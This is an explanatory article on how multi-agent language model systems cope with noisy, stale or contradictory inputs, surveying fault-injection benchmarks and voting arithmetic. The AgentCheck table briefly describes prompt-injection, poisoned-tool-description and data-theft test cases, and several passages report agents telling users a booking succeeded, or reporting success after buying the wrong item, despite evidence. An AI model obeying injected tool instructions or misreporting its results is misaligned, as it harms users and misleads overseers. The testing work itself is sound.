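# Robustness of multi-agent language model systems to noisy, stale or contradictory inputs

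## What can go wrong with the inputs of a team of language models?

A multi-agent language model system runs several large language models, or several copies of one, on the same job and combines what they produce. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to reply in ordinary language. Developers build such teams because one model may catch what another misses, and because a long job is easier to handle in parts. Commercial products such as Amazon's Bedrock service now support teams in which supervisor agents coordinate specialised ones (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*).

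A user's question may contain typing errors, a retrieved document may be out of date, and two documents may disagree. A single model faces these problems too, but in a team, much of what each model reads was written by another model. A bad input can therefore reach a model after another has already restated it as a confident claim.

### How a team passes information along

An agent is one language model call, or a loop of calls, with its own instructions, its own context (the text the model reads when it replies) and sometimes tools such as web search. In the loop described in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a history of the agent's actions and observations and picks an action, usually a tool call. The environment returns a result, and the software adds the action and the result to the history, which the model receives at the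 next step. A wrong observation at step two is therefore still in the history at step ten, unless the software has cut it because the history grew too long.

For a whole system they write S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, and C the communication topology, meaning who passes information to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, which covers how to merge the agents' outputs, whether a coordinator may overrule an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. A defect travels along the same paths as everything else, so C is the part to look at first:

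```
Single-call baseline:  prompt → one model → answer
Ensemble:              prompt → agents, each alone → aggregator → answer
Debate:                prompt → agents ⇄ agents → vote or arbitrator → answer
Hierarchy:             prompt → coordinator → specialists → coordinator → answer
Controller:            prompt → debate → check → answer, or a stricter second try
```

The single-call baseline is one model answering once, and researchers use it to find out whether a team is worth its cost. De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) ran all five of these arrangements on banking-risk questions in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, and they call the baseline a "flat pipeline". The "single-agent system" of Kim and colleagues differs from the baseline because its one agent runs in a loop and can look things up and reconsider.

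In an ensemble, the agents answer independently and an aggregator combines their outputs into one answer. The aggregator may be a rule, such as a majority vote, or another model call, and the choice matters when the input is bad. Kim and colleagues concatenate the outputs without comparing them, while in the banking study three analysts hand their reports to a consensus builder. A vote over final ratings ignores the reasons behind them, including any remark by an analyst that the capital figures looked odd.

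Debate lets the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, counts an arrangement as debate only if two or more agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. That excludes one-way feedback and a single agent reflecting on its own draft. The debate in the banking study is a borderline case because it consists of an optimist, a pessimist and an arbitrator, with three calls in all and no room for a second exchange. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) distinguishes voting, where repeated samples run in parallel, from debate, where each round depends on the outputs of the previous one. Members of a voting ensemble therefore cannot mislead or correct each other.

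A hierarchy has a coordinator that divides the task among specialists and combines their results. In the banking study, four specialists cover credit, market, liquidity and operational risk, and a further model call writes the synthesis. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) calls this arrangement "centralised", as do Kim and colleagues, and reserves "hierarchical" for fixed chains and trees of subtasks. Specialists may receive only their own part of the problem, in which case only the coordinator brings the parts back together.

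A controller switches between such arrangements. The one in the banking study starts with a debate and can require a stricter synthesis if the result loses coherence or mixes up dates. It needs at least four model calls, and more when it intervenes.

### One bank file and its defects

One prompt in the data set of de la Chica and colleagues is a request for a quarterly supervisory review of Banco Norte, an invented Spanish retail bank. It lists a CET1 ratio of 10.8% (the bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity, as a share of its risk-weighted assets), a liquidity coverage ratio of 104% (easily sold assets as a share of the cash that could flow out in a month of stress), a non-performing loan ratio of 1.8%, and three further figures on trading risk, operational losses and short-term funding. The reviewer must assess systemic risk, give a clear risk rating and recommend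 specific measures. The data set also includes perturbed versions of this prompt, which the researchers changed in controlled ways to test the systems.

**Contradiction** means two statements that cannot both be true. In one version of the file, an internal note describes Banco Norte's capital as both comfortably above target and below the recovery trigger, the level at which a bank has to turn to its plan for restoring its finances. The figure of 10.8% does not show which description is correct, because the original prompt gives neither the target nor the trigger. Another version reports both "contained volatility" and severe losses from revaluing the bank's positions at market prices. This conflict is weaker, because a bank can lose heavily in a calm market if it holds the wrong positions. A good analyst would try to reconcile the two statements before deciding that the file is faulty.

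**Ambiguity** means that a word, a name or a question can be understood in more than one way. A second version replaces concrete references with phrases such as "that buffer" and "that exposure". Banco Norte has a capital buffer and a liquidity buffer, so two agents can each choose a sensible reading, reach different conclusions and appear to disagree about the bank when they only disagree about what the phrase means. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models know when not to answer, distinguishes background that lacks a detail needed for the answer from a question that leaves open what the user wants. Another document can supply the missing detail, but resolving an unclear question usually requires asking the user.

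**Stale information** was correct when recorded but has since been superseded. The Banco Norte file with the contradictory capital note also mixes reporting periods from the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2024, and the file with "that buffer" includes exposure data nine months old. Without dates, an old capital ratio looks the same as a new one. Kirichenko and colleagues use "stale" differently, for questions about events after a model's training, where the outdated fact is in the model and the prompt may be sound. Both problems can occur together, for instance when an agent has to choose between an old filing and even older information its model learned in training.

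**Overload** is an excess of material that may all be true but makes it hard to tell what matters. The first perturbed file adds unaudited ratios, exposures net of guarantees, caveats about settlement delays, changed management adjustments and a note on excluded hedging desks. The models have to work out which of these are relevant to the rating.

**Surface noise** consists of typing errors or stray punctuation that leave the meaning recoverable. For example, a Banco Norte prompt might give a "liqudity covrage ratio" of 104%. If a clerk types 18.0% for 10.8%, the slip is just as small, but it is a false statement rather than surface noise, because no reader can recover the true figure from it.

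The perturbed versions of this file combine these defects, as real files tend to. This makes them realistic, but it also makes a team's errors hard to diagnose. When a team gets the capital section wrong, the cause could be the contradictory note, the old quarter's data or the many caveats.

### Where the defect enters

The contradictory note is a shared defect if it is in the prompt that every agent receives. If the prompt is clean but one analyst retrieves Banco Norte's 2024 filing while the others retrieve the current one, the defect is local, meaning it reaches only some of the agents.

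Bad information can also enter through messages between agents. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that relies on a stale cache and reports a software deployment as successful while live monitoring shows failing health checks. Messages can also damage sound information. Kim and colleagues point out that a team has to compress its overall context into messages, which loses detail. For example, a specialist's "10.8%, but the internal note disagrees" can reach the coordinator as "10.8%". Pitre and colleagues describe related failures that arise between agents rather than within any one of them. A weak claim can gain acceptance through repetition, or a useful correction can be lost because no agent takes it up before the final answer.

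The last entry point is a state that all the agents edit, such as a spreadsheet, a file or a shared memory. A local error can become a shared one here, for example when one agent writes the 2024 ratio into the sheet and the others then read that cell. An agent may also read a figure and finish its section with the old number after another agent has updated it.

Jury theory provides a formal argument, older than language models, for distinguishing shared defects from local ones. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors all have the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly, and that their votes are independent given the truth. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines what the independence condition requires.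 The condition holds if every juror has a separate piece of evidence, so that the truth affects each vote directly. It fails in a courtroom because all the jurors see the same body of evidence, and the truth affects their votes only through that evidence.

They illustrate the difference with an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not change what the observer expects of the eleventh. In their model, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Voting removes the noise in how jurors read the evidence but not the noise in the evidence itself.

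Suppose the jurors share evidence that points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it as an ideal observer would 70% of the time. A single juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, where the second term covers jurors who reach the truth by accident because they misread misleading evidence. A majority of three is right about 73% of the time. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% but cannot exceed it. If each juror were instead right 66% of the time on separate, independent evidence, the majority's accuracy would approach 100%.

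This theorem is about idealised jurors, so it applies to language models only with caution. Copies of one model may misread a sentence in the same way, which violates even the weaker kind of independence that Dietrich and List assume. Their jurors must also vote guilty or not guilty, whereas an agent can reply that the file contradicts itself. But the theorem shows why adding analysts is the wrong remedy for the note on Banco Norte's capital. Ten analysts can compensate for one careless reading, but not for a fault in the note itself, because they all read the same note.

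The natural defence against a local defect is to compare inputs, since another agent may hold the current filing. In an ensemble, this comparison can happen only at the aggregator, and in a debate only after the first exchange. In a hierarchy it may never happen, if no other specialist deals with capital. A majority vote is also a poor way to choose between filings, because when two of three analysts hold the outdated 2024 filing, the majority favours it. The team should decide by the date on the document, which it can do only if the agents pass that date on.

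When all the agents receive the same defective input, they can look for signs of the defect in the text, or someone can check another source, such as the latest filing or the person who sent the file. Looking in the text works for a contradiction because the text contains both conflicting statements. Only an outside check can show that a single undated figure is out of date.

### Three meanings of "robust"

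A team that handles these defects well is called robust, but the word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a system can be robust in one sense but not in another.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, which says a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". By this definition, a team of language models is robust if its score stays the same when its inputs get worse. The definition doesn't specify what should earn a high score.

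*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) sets out a method for testing language software by its behaviour. In its invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should make no difference, such as adding typing errors, and checks that the output stays the same. The tester can do this without knowing the right answer. A companion test makes changes that should shift the output in a particular way, so whether an unchanged output is a fault depends on how the input was changed.

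The third meaning is honesty about the input. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as refraining from a direct answer, which includes saying "I don't know", stating caveats, answering only part of a question, or pointing out which part has no answer. Their example is a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight.

Suppose three teams all rate Banco Norte "moderate" on the clean file, then receive the version with the contradictory capital note. The first team again answers "moderate" and does not mention the note. It passes the invariance test, and it also keeps its score if the marking scheme treats the clean rating as correct. But if the bank is below its recovery trigger, this is a silent failure, meaning that the supervisor gets a wrong result with no error or warning. The second team declines to rate capital until someone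 supplies a dated filing, and reports on liquidity and credit from the undisputed figures. It is the most open of the three about the file, but it has changed its answer. Because the prompt required a clear risk rating, a model judge (a language model that scores answers against a rubric) may well deduct marks. The third team raises its rating to "high" without giving a reason, which may look prudent but leaves the reader unaware that the file is inconsistent.

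A fourth reply would come close to meeting all three standards by giving a rating of "moderate" based on the stated 10.8% and calling it provisional because the internal note on capital contradicts itself. This reply is good only if there is some reason to trust the 10.8% more than the note. Candour can also go too far, since a team that hedged every rating would never miss a bad file but would be of little use to a supervisor. With a misspelled "liqudity", the standards do not conflict, because the rating should stay the same and the file contains nothing the supervisor needs to hear about.

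## How do researchers produce defective inputs for a test?

Researchers take a working task, damage its input in a controlled way and compare the results with those from the clean input. They need this comparison because a poor answer to a defective input proves little if the agents also do badly on the clean one. Engineers call this method fault injection and have long used it on hardware and ordinary software. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, points out that many real faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

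### What the tester changes

The smallest changes are to characters. A program can insert punctuation at random places, which might turn "liquidity coverage ratio of 104%" into "liqui;dity cover,age ratio of 104%". To reproduce mistakes that people actually make, researchers can use misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories, which preserve each one along with its correction. This might turn "sovereign exposure" into "soverign exposure". Both methods must leave figures unchanged, because a mistyped figure makes the statement false instead of only adding surface noise.

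Changes to meaning are harder to automate. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite the user's request before it reaches a team. In their example, the user wants a function that takes 10% off orders over $100, and the rewritten request adds that the discount must not exceed $5. Ten per cent of such an order is always more than $10, so they expect a good team to ask which rule to change. They count code that takes $5 off every large order as a failure to identify the conflict, but shops often cap their discounts, and a programmer could reasonably write such code. The vague references and mixed reporting periods in the Banco Norte file are also changes of meaning.

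Some tests imitate the errors software makes when it turns a PDF or a scan into text. Suppose a table in Banco Norte's report lists a capital ratio of 9.6% for 2024 and 10.8% for 2025. If the tester swaps the two columns of figures but not the headings, the agents read 9.6% as the current ratio. Both figures are genuine, so nothing looks wrong. A scanning error might instead drop the decimal point and turn 10.8% into 108%, which any banker would question.

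A tester can also change what a tool returns and leave the user's request as it is. In one test case from *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), the user asks for India's most recent population figure. The clean tool response gives about 1.43 billion for 2024, and the perturbed one gives about 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. The perturbed response includes the year, so an agent that checks the year can tell that the figure is old.

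Some researchers interfere with message delivery. In an example from Jia and colleagues, agent B tells agent A to go to the next page of a website, and A moves from page 4 to page 5. In the perturbed run, the software delivers the message three times, and A ends up on page 7 unless it notices that the copies have the same ID. Other researchers corrupt what an agent writes. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) introduces two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject, for putting mistakes into agents' responses. *Aegis* uses a language model to add context-appropriate errors to successful team runs, producing 9,533 records labelled with the faulty agent and the kind of error.

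### Choices that decide what a test can show

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the user messages and tool responses that single agents receive, and requires that each perturbed task still have a solution. User messages can be ambiguous, contradictory or full of irrelevant detail, drift off topic, or test the limits of what the agent knows. Tool responses can fail, arrive incomplete, contain errors, mislead, or surround the useful part with irrelevant material.

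A language model G writes this noise, following instructions θ. Wang and colleagues adjust the instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, and then apply the result to all 24 models in the test:

θ* = arg max L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to G(x; θ) being solvable

Here x is the clean input, A_ref is the reference agent and L is the loss in its performance. Because a solution still exists, the researchers can attribute a failure to the agent rather than to an impossible task. For the same reason, the test cannot measure one aspect of honesty, which is whether an agent would admit that a question has no answer. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, but the researchers had tuned the noise to do harm, and noise from ordinary users may reduce accuracy less.

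Results also depend on where and when researchers add the noise. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with noise in the user's messages and to 61% with noise in the tool responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a user meant but not what a broken tool would have returned. Most models also did worst when the noise arrived midway through a task, perhaps because by then they were relying more heavily on the information they had gathered. When testing a team of agents, researchers must also choose whether the agents share a defect or only one receives it.

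Testers must also decide how severe a fault is and how long it lasts. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and built a mix of faults from the failures they found. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In their mix, 71.2% of faults are explicit error messages, 19.1% are wrong or malformed content, and 9.7% are delays or missing replies. Of all the faults, 91.3% are permanent, meaning that every later matching call also fails.

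These faults lowered the average task-completion score of single agents from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of two related open models, the one with 120 billion parameters did not keep a detectably larger share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion. People are more likely to report a fault that persists, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile and do not claim that it gives everyday failure rates. They took only the kinds of fault and their persistence from the reports, and set the intensity of the character and word changes by hand.

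A fair comparison needs paired runs that differ only in the fault. Iannillo and colleagues fix a seed, a number that determines a program's random choices, so that the injector makes the same decisions each time. Those decisions stay the same only while the agent makes the same tool calls, and language models can vary from run to run. The team therefore compares runs with the same task and seed, and includes a control in which the injector passes everything through unchanged. Mazumder and Lia instead record every tool response in a clean run and replay them, changing only one. If the faulty response leads the agent to make a call that was not in the clean run, the software sends that call to the real tool, so the two runs match exactly only until the agent changes course.

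Finally, the tester has to check that the fault reached the agent. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 runs with fault injection switched on, no fault occurred. In at least 17 of these, the agent had not called a tool. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. With the 55 runs left out, the measured fall in the task-completion score is 67% rather than 60%. The number of faults also depended on how often an agent called its tools, from an average of 1.8 per run with one software framework to 8.6 with another, so a framework may look fragile simply because it was exposed to more faults.

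Some published results may have the same problem. On the airline tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*, each of the 16 listed models has exactly the same average score with questions that probe the limits of its knowledge as with clean input. The noise may never have taken effect, although the models may instead have been perfectly resilient to it.

### Tool failures and bad data in AgentCheck

Mazumder and Lia's July 2026 test has ten cases for each of twelve types of tool fault. They ran it on five single-agent configurations using four models, one of them in two set-ups. Because no configuration had more than one agent, the results show what one member of a team might do with a bad tool response before any other agent could correct it.

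| Fault | What the agent receives | What counts as a pass | Mean passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No response in time | Admits this and invents nothing | 8.6 |
| Server error | An error message | Reports the error | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | A refusal | Reports it and tries no workaround | 8.8 |
| Changed format | A renamed or missing field | Notices the mismatch | 10.0 |
| Stale data | An outdated value | Flags doubt about the date | 5.0 |
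| Contradiction | Conflicting values from two tools | Acknowledges the conflict | 5.2 |
| Wrong answer | An answer to a different question | Notices the mismatch | 4.6 |
| Silent empty result | No data and no error | Treats the data as missing, not as a "no" | 4.2 |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions in the response | Does not follow them | 10.0 |
| Poisoned description | A covert instruction in the tool's description | Does not follow it | 9.2 |
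| False claim | A made-up fact | Does not repeat it | 9.8 |
| Data theft | An instruction to send user data elsewhere | Makes no such call | 7.8 |

Agents passed most of the cases where the tool visibly failed (the first four rows) but only about half of those where it returned bad data without an error (the next four). In the India example, three of the five configurations presented the 2011 census figure as current. Agents scored high on made-up facts, however, possibly because a made-up fact clashes with what the model learned in training, while an old census figure was once correct.

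With ten cases per type, small differences mean little. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, passed one wrong-answer case in the main comparison and three when Mazumder and Lia reran it as a baseline for testing fixes. The gap between visible failures (about 37 passes out of 40) and bad data (19) is much larger. But Mazumder and Lia wrote all the bad-data cases themselves and adapted most of the execution cases from an existing benchmark, so part of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. They ask readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis.

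They also tested fixes on Llama. Software that retries failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from three to ten, but its passes on stale data fell from four to three. Stale data doesn't trigger a retry, and a retry wouldn't update an outdated source. The timeout result is probably too favourable, because AgentCheck changes only one response and the second attempt gets the real one. Passes on permission-denied cases also rose from three to ten, although a real refusal would normally still be in force a moment later. Retrying would help much less against the mostly permanent faults that Iannillo and colleagues found in public reports.

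### Tests that reach inside a team

*MAS-FIRE* and the tool llmmas-otel can damage communication within a team of agents. Jia and colleagues define fifteen faults. Eight are errors in a single agent's work, such as forgetting an observation, inventing a fact or choosing the wrong tool. The other seven concern the team. Two agents may have overlapping roles, an agent may trust another blindly, or the user's instructions may be contradictory or vague. Messages may also loop between agents, arrive in large numbers or reach agents that have no use for them.

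Jia and colleagues produce these faults by changing prompts, intercepting and rewriting agents' outputs, or altering how messages are routed. In one example, a user asks for a silk scarf, and the injector changes the agent's order to wool socks, which are out of stock. A weak team buys a wool scarf instead and reports success, while a better one has a verifier that rechecks the user's request and orders the silk scarf. The team can recover because the original request is unchanged. If the injector had changed the request itself, the team would have nothing to check the order against.

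Researchers tested three team architectures and found that designs in which agents review and repeat their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. More capable models reasoned better about meaning but did not always help, because they followed instructions more strictly and so were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, software that wraps around an existing team of agents. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents. It can also make a tool or model call slow, unavailable or malformed, and a tester can aim the fault at a particular agent or phase of work. The software records clean and faulty runs in the same format so that a developer can compare them step by step. Shortening a message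 is the fault most like the defects in the Banco Norte file, since it could cut off a caveat. None of the current faults replaces a statement with a plausible false one.

So far the developers have tested it only with delays. In a simple team of a planner and a coder, delaying the message between them by one second added about 1.3 seconds to the total time. In ChatDev, a larger team that writes software, the same kind of delay added 59 seconds on average, but the median was 6.6 seconds. A few very long runs must account for much of that average, and some of them might have been long without the delay.

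### When a failed test is evidence

When an agent accepts a false tool response, a researcher may conclude that it ignored evidence to the contrary. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examines when a test can support that conclusion. An agent chooses its own tool calls, so in some runs it never sees the contrary evidence.

In the main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The injector blocks the change but returns a message reporting success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards looks up the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In another, the agent looks up the reservation before replying and still tells the customer that the flight has changed, so only this run shows an agent disregarding evidence it had already seen.

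He and colleagues define this in terms of time. T_E is the step by which the agent has received enough evidence to refute the false statement, and T_S is the step at which it first uses the fact in question, correctly or not. If the evidence never arrives, T_E is infinite. An agent "adopts" a fault if it treats the false statement as true at least once. Adoption counts as happening despite timely evidence only if T_E < T_S. The evidence must also come from a source at least as authoritative as the false response, concern the same thing, be unaltered by the injector, and be sufficient given what the agent can know.

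Their four faults move a return flight to an earlier date, change the recorded payment type, replace the option a customer ordered, or block an update while reporting success. They accepted a case only after finding a permitted series of steps that would let an agent see the evidence in time, and they chose 30 cases for each fault. An agent faced the faulty version of a task only if it had solved the clean version. Five single-agent configurations produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189 of them.

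The main analysis uses one run per case and configuration. For the blocked update, agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those they never saw the evidence, and in 27 they saw it only after using the false statement, so only 17 runs support the claim that agents relied on a false report despite timely evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs but never saw the evidence, so its 100% adoption rate doesn't show how it would have responded to that evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault in only one.

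The result is much clearer for the changed return date, which agents adopted in all 149 runs. The same tool response contained the outbound flight, so an agent could see, without looking anything up, that the customer would be returning before leaving. The two descriptions of capital in Banco Norte's internal note are a similar contradiction. Agents adopted the changed payment type in 89 of 150 runs, and there too the evidence was in the same response.

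Small details of the interface changed the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to look up the reservation again, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115. Of the 17 agents that adopted the fault after seeing the evidence, 14 still endorsed the false statement at the end, whereas 26 of the 27 that saw the evidence late had dropped it, though dropping it does not undo any booking already made because of it.

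He and colleagues therefore recommend that testers check when the evidence arrived in every run and report each claim with the number of runs that can support it. Testers should separately count preventing an error, changing position later and repairing the damage. They should also check automated judges against human readers, since a judge may detect an error without finding when the agent first relied on it.

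By this standard, the India example in AgentCheck is sound evidence of carelessness, because the year was in the response. When Iannillo and colleagues substitute words in a tool response, the agent may have nothing to compare them with, and a low score then shows only that the fault did harm. Testing teams of agents would require more detailed records than He and colleagues kept, because one agent may see the evidence while another uses the false statement. A tester would have to record when each agent saw the evidence and when it used the false statement, and check whether the evidence passed between them.

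### Defects that few tests cover

Few studies of agent teams test ambiguity separately. *MAS-FIRE* includes vague instructions among its fifteen faults, and the banking study's "that buffer" file combines ambiguity with old data. Results for single agents are also hard to apply to teams. Wang and colleagues report that contradictory instructions do the most damage of any user noise and that ambiguity does little. But in their retail tasks, ambiguity lowered the score more than contradiction did for all 17 listed models, so which of the two is worse seems to depend on the task.

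Stale information also gets little coverage. AgentCheck has ten cases, and in each one a single agent reads an old value from a tool. In a multi-agent system, an agent's information can also be out of date because another agent's update arrives late or not at all. llmmas-otel can delay or drop such an update, but its developers have measured only the effect on running time.

Tool-fault tests reveal little about surface noise. Minor character errors make up about 1.4% of the fault mix that Iannillo and colleagues use, so most of the evidence on typing errors comes from tests that change the question instead. Intermittent faults were rarer, accounting for 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in their experiment. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, whereas the perturbed Banco Norte files contain several at once.

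## Does voting among many copies of a model cancel noise in the question?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Voting exploits this variation. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. In five independent attempts, the chance of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The chance of four is 25.9% and of five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. For any odd number of votes n and single-attempt accuracy p, the probability that the majority is right is

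P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n attempts are right.

| Right on one attempt | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 75% | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 0% |

As more copies vote, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer on a single attempt. With enough votes, the winner is therefore the model's most common answer. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, for example with 40% of the votes if each wrong answer gets less than that.

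Typing errors in the question reach every copy, and their effect on the vote depends on how high p, the chance that a single copy answers correctly, was to begin with and how far they lower it. If they lower p from 80% to 75%, the gap between clean and noisy scores shrinks from 5 points with one attempt to less than half a point with 25 votes. If they lower p from 60% to 55%, the gap grows from 5 points to 15 with 25 votes and closes only with many more. If they lower p from 60% to 40%, the gap grows from 20 points to 69 with 25 votes, and no number of votes will close it, because the wrong answer is now the most common one.

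Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to be independent and each to be right more than half the time. Separate attempts by one model at an identically worded question are independent random draws, unless the agents read each other's answers. But a misspelling that leads most copies to the same wrong reading of the question violates the second condition.

### A test on misspelled mathematics problems

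*More Agents Helps but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the damage from noise in the question is repaired by voting. The researchers used Agent Forest, in which software sends a question to the same model up to 25 times with different random seeds, extracts the final answer from each reply and picks the most common one. A conference version followed in July 2026 as *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*.

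The six open models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The four question sets were GSM8K (about 1,300 school word problems), MATH (competition problems), the multiple-choice mathematics questions in MMLU, and MultiArith (180 short arithmetic problems).

The researchers created one kind of noise by inserting random punctuation marks, equal in number to 10, 30 or 50% of the question's length. The method comes from *ArithmAttack*, by Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, and neither adds nor deletes words. In one problem, Megan earns 8 points for each bag of cans she recycles, has 14 bags and does not recycle 5 of them. With 50% punctuation, the question begins "Megan .; earned?; ? 8 . points?", and one model multiplied 8 by 14 and answered 112 instead of 72. A single reply can't show that the punctuation caused the mistake, since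 a small model might also fail to subtract the five bags without the added punctuation.

Two other kinds of noise imitate human typing. WikiTypo replaces words with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected the more than 40,000 misspellings it draws on. R²ATA adds typing errors chosen to lower performance, such as doubled or missing letters, to the words that matter most to the question.

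The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six models and four sets of questions.

| Input | 1 agent | 5 agents | 25 agents | Gap to clean, 1 agent | Gap to clean, 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8 | 76.0 | 80.8 | – | – |
| Punctuation, 10% | 67.2 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Punctuation, 30% | 66.0 | 73.0 | 77.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Punctuation, 50% | 65.2 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
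| R²ATA slips | 66.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| All six inputs | 65.8 | 72.7 | 77.4 | – | – |

Voting raised accuracy across all inputs by 11.6 points, of which 6.9 came with the first five agents and 9.7 with the first ten. But clean scores rose as much as noisy ones, so none of the gaps between them narrowed.

Alavi and colleagues write that five to ten agents largely neutralise punctuation noise, but also that a group is as vulnerable to noise as a single model. These statements are consistent if they use different baselines. Five agents reading a question with 50% punctuation score 71.8%, which is better than one agent reading the clean question (68.8%) but about 4 points below five agents reading the clean question. Adding agents can therefore recover the accuracy that a single model loses to noise, but cleaning up the question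 as well could raise accuracy further.

The averages also combine sets of questions with very different losses. Wikipedia misspellings lowered scores on GSM8K by 19 points, with one agent and with 25. On MATH the loss grew from about 8 points with one agent to 11 with 25, and on MMLU it stayed near 6. On MultiArith there was no loss, and with 25 agents every model answered every misspelled problem correctly. Even with one agent, no model's score moved by more than about a point. Perhaps these short problems contained few words that the software could replace, in which case the results are weak evidence of how well the models read misspellings.

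The GSM8K results fit the voting arithmetic well. Llama and Mistral had the lowest single-attempt scores, and adding agents widened the gap between their clean and misspelled scores, from 17 points to 20 for Llama and from 16 to 25 for Mistral. For the four stronger models, the gap narrowed by about 3 to 4 points, but even Qwen3-14B, the least affected, lost 10 points with 25 agents. Since 25 votes remove most of the random variation in a strong model's answers, the misspellings must have changed its most common answer on many of these questions. Some replacements may have made a problem hard for anyone to read, which a test with human readers could check.

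Small changes in these figures deserve little weight. The researchers generated 25 replies per question and divided them into groups, so they had five groups of five but only one group of 25. On MATH, all the 25-agent scores are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions, so one question would move the score by a full percentage point. The data show that the gap persisted, but they are too imprecise to show that it grew on average.

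### How many right answers does the noise flip?

The study's other measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong when the researchers add noise. If a model gets 80 questions right on clean input and 8 of those wrong on noisy input, the rate is 8/80, or 0.10.

The formula that Alavi and colleagues print is different, because its numerator counts every wrong answer after noise:

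Definition in words: (right on clean input and wrong on noisy input) ÷ (right on clean input)

Printed formula: (wrong on noisy input) ÷ (right on clean input)

On MATH with 25 agents, Mistral scored 18% on clean input and 12% with Wikipedia misspellings. The printed formula divides the share of wrong answers with misspellings by the share of right answers on clean input. This gives 0.88 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.9, although the text says that the rate lies between 0 and 1. The researchers probably followed the definition in their text and left a condition out of the formula, but only their code could confirm this. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.1% with Wikipedia misspellings, so the noise must have made at least 8.7 ÷ 80.8, or 11%, of the right answers wrong. The reported rate, typically above 0.10 with 25 agents, is consistent with that definition.

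They also describe the effect of adding agents on the rate inconsistently. In one passage they say the rate falls as the group grows, and in another they say it stays almost constant. This is partly because the rate fell on the easier sets, GSM8K and MultiArith, but hardly changed on MATH.

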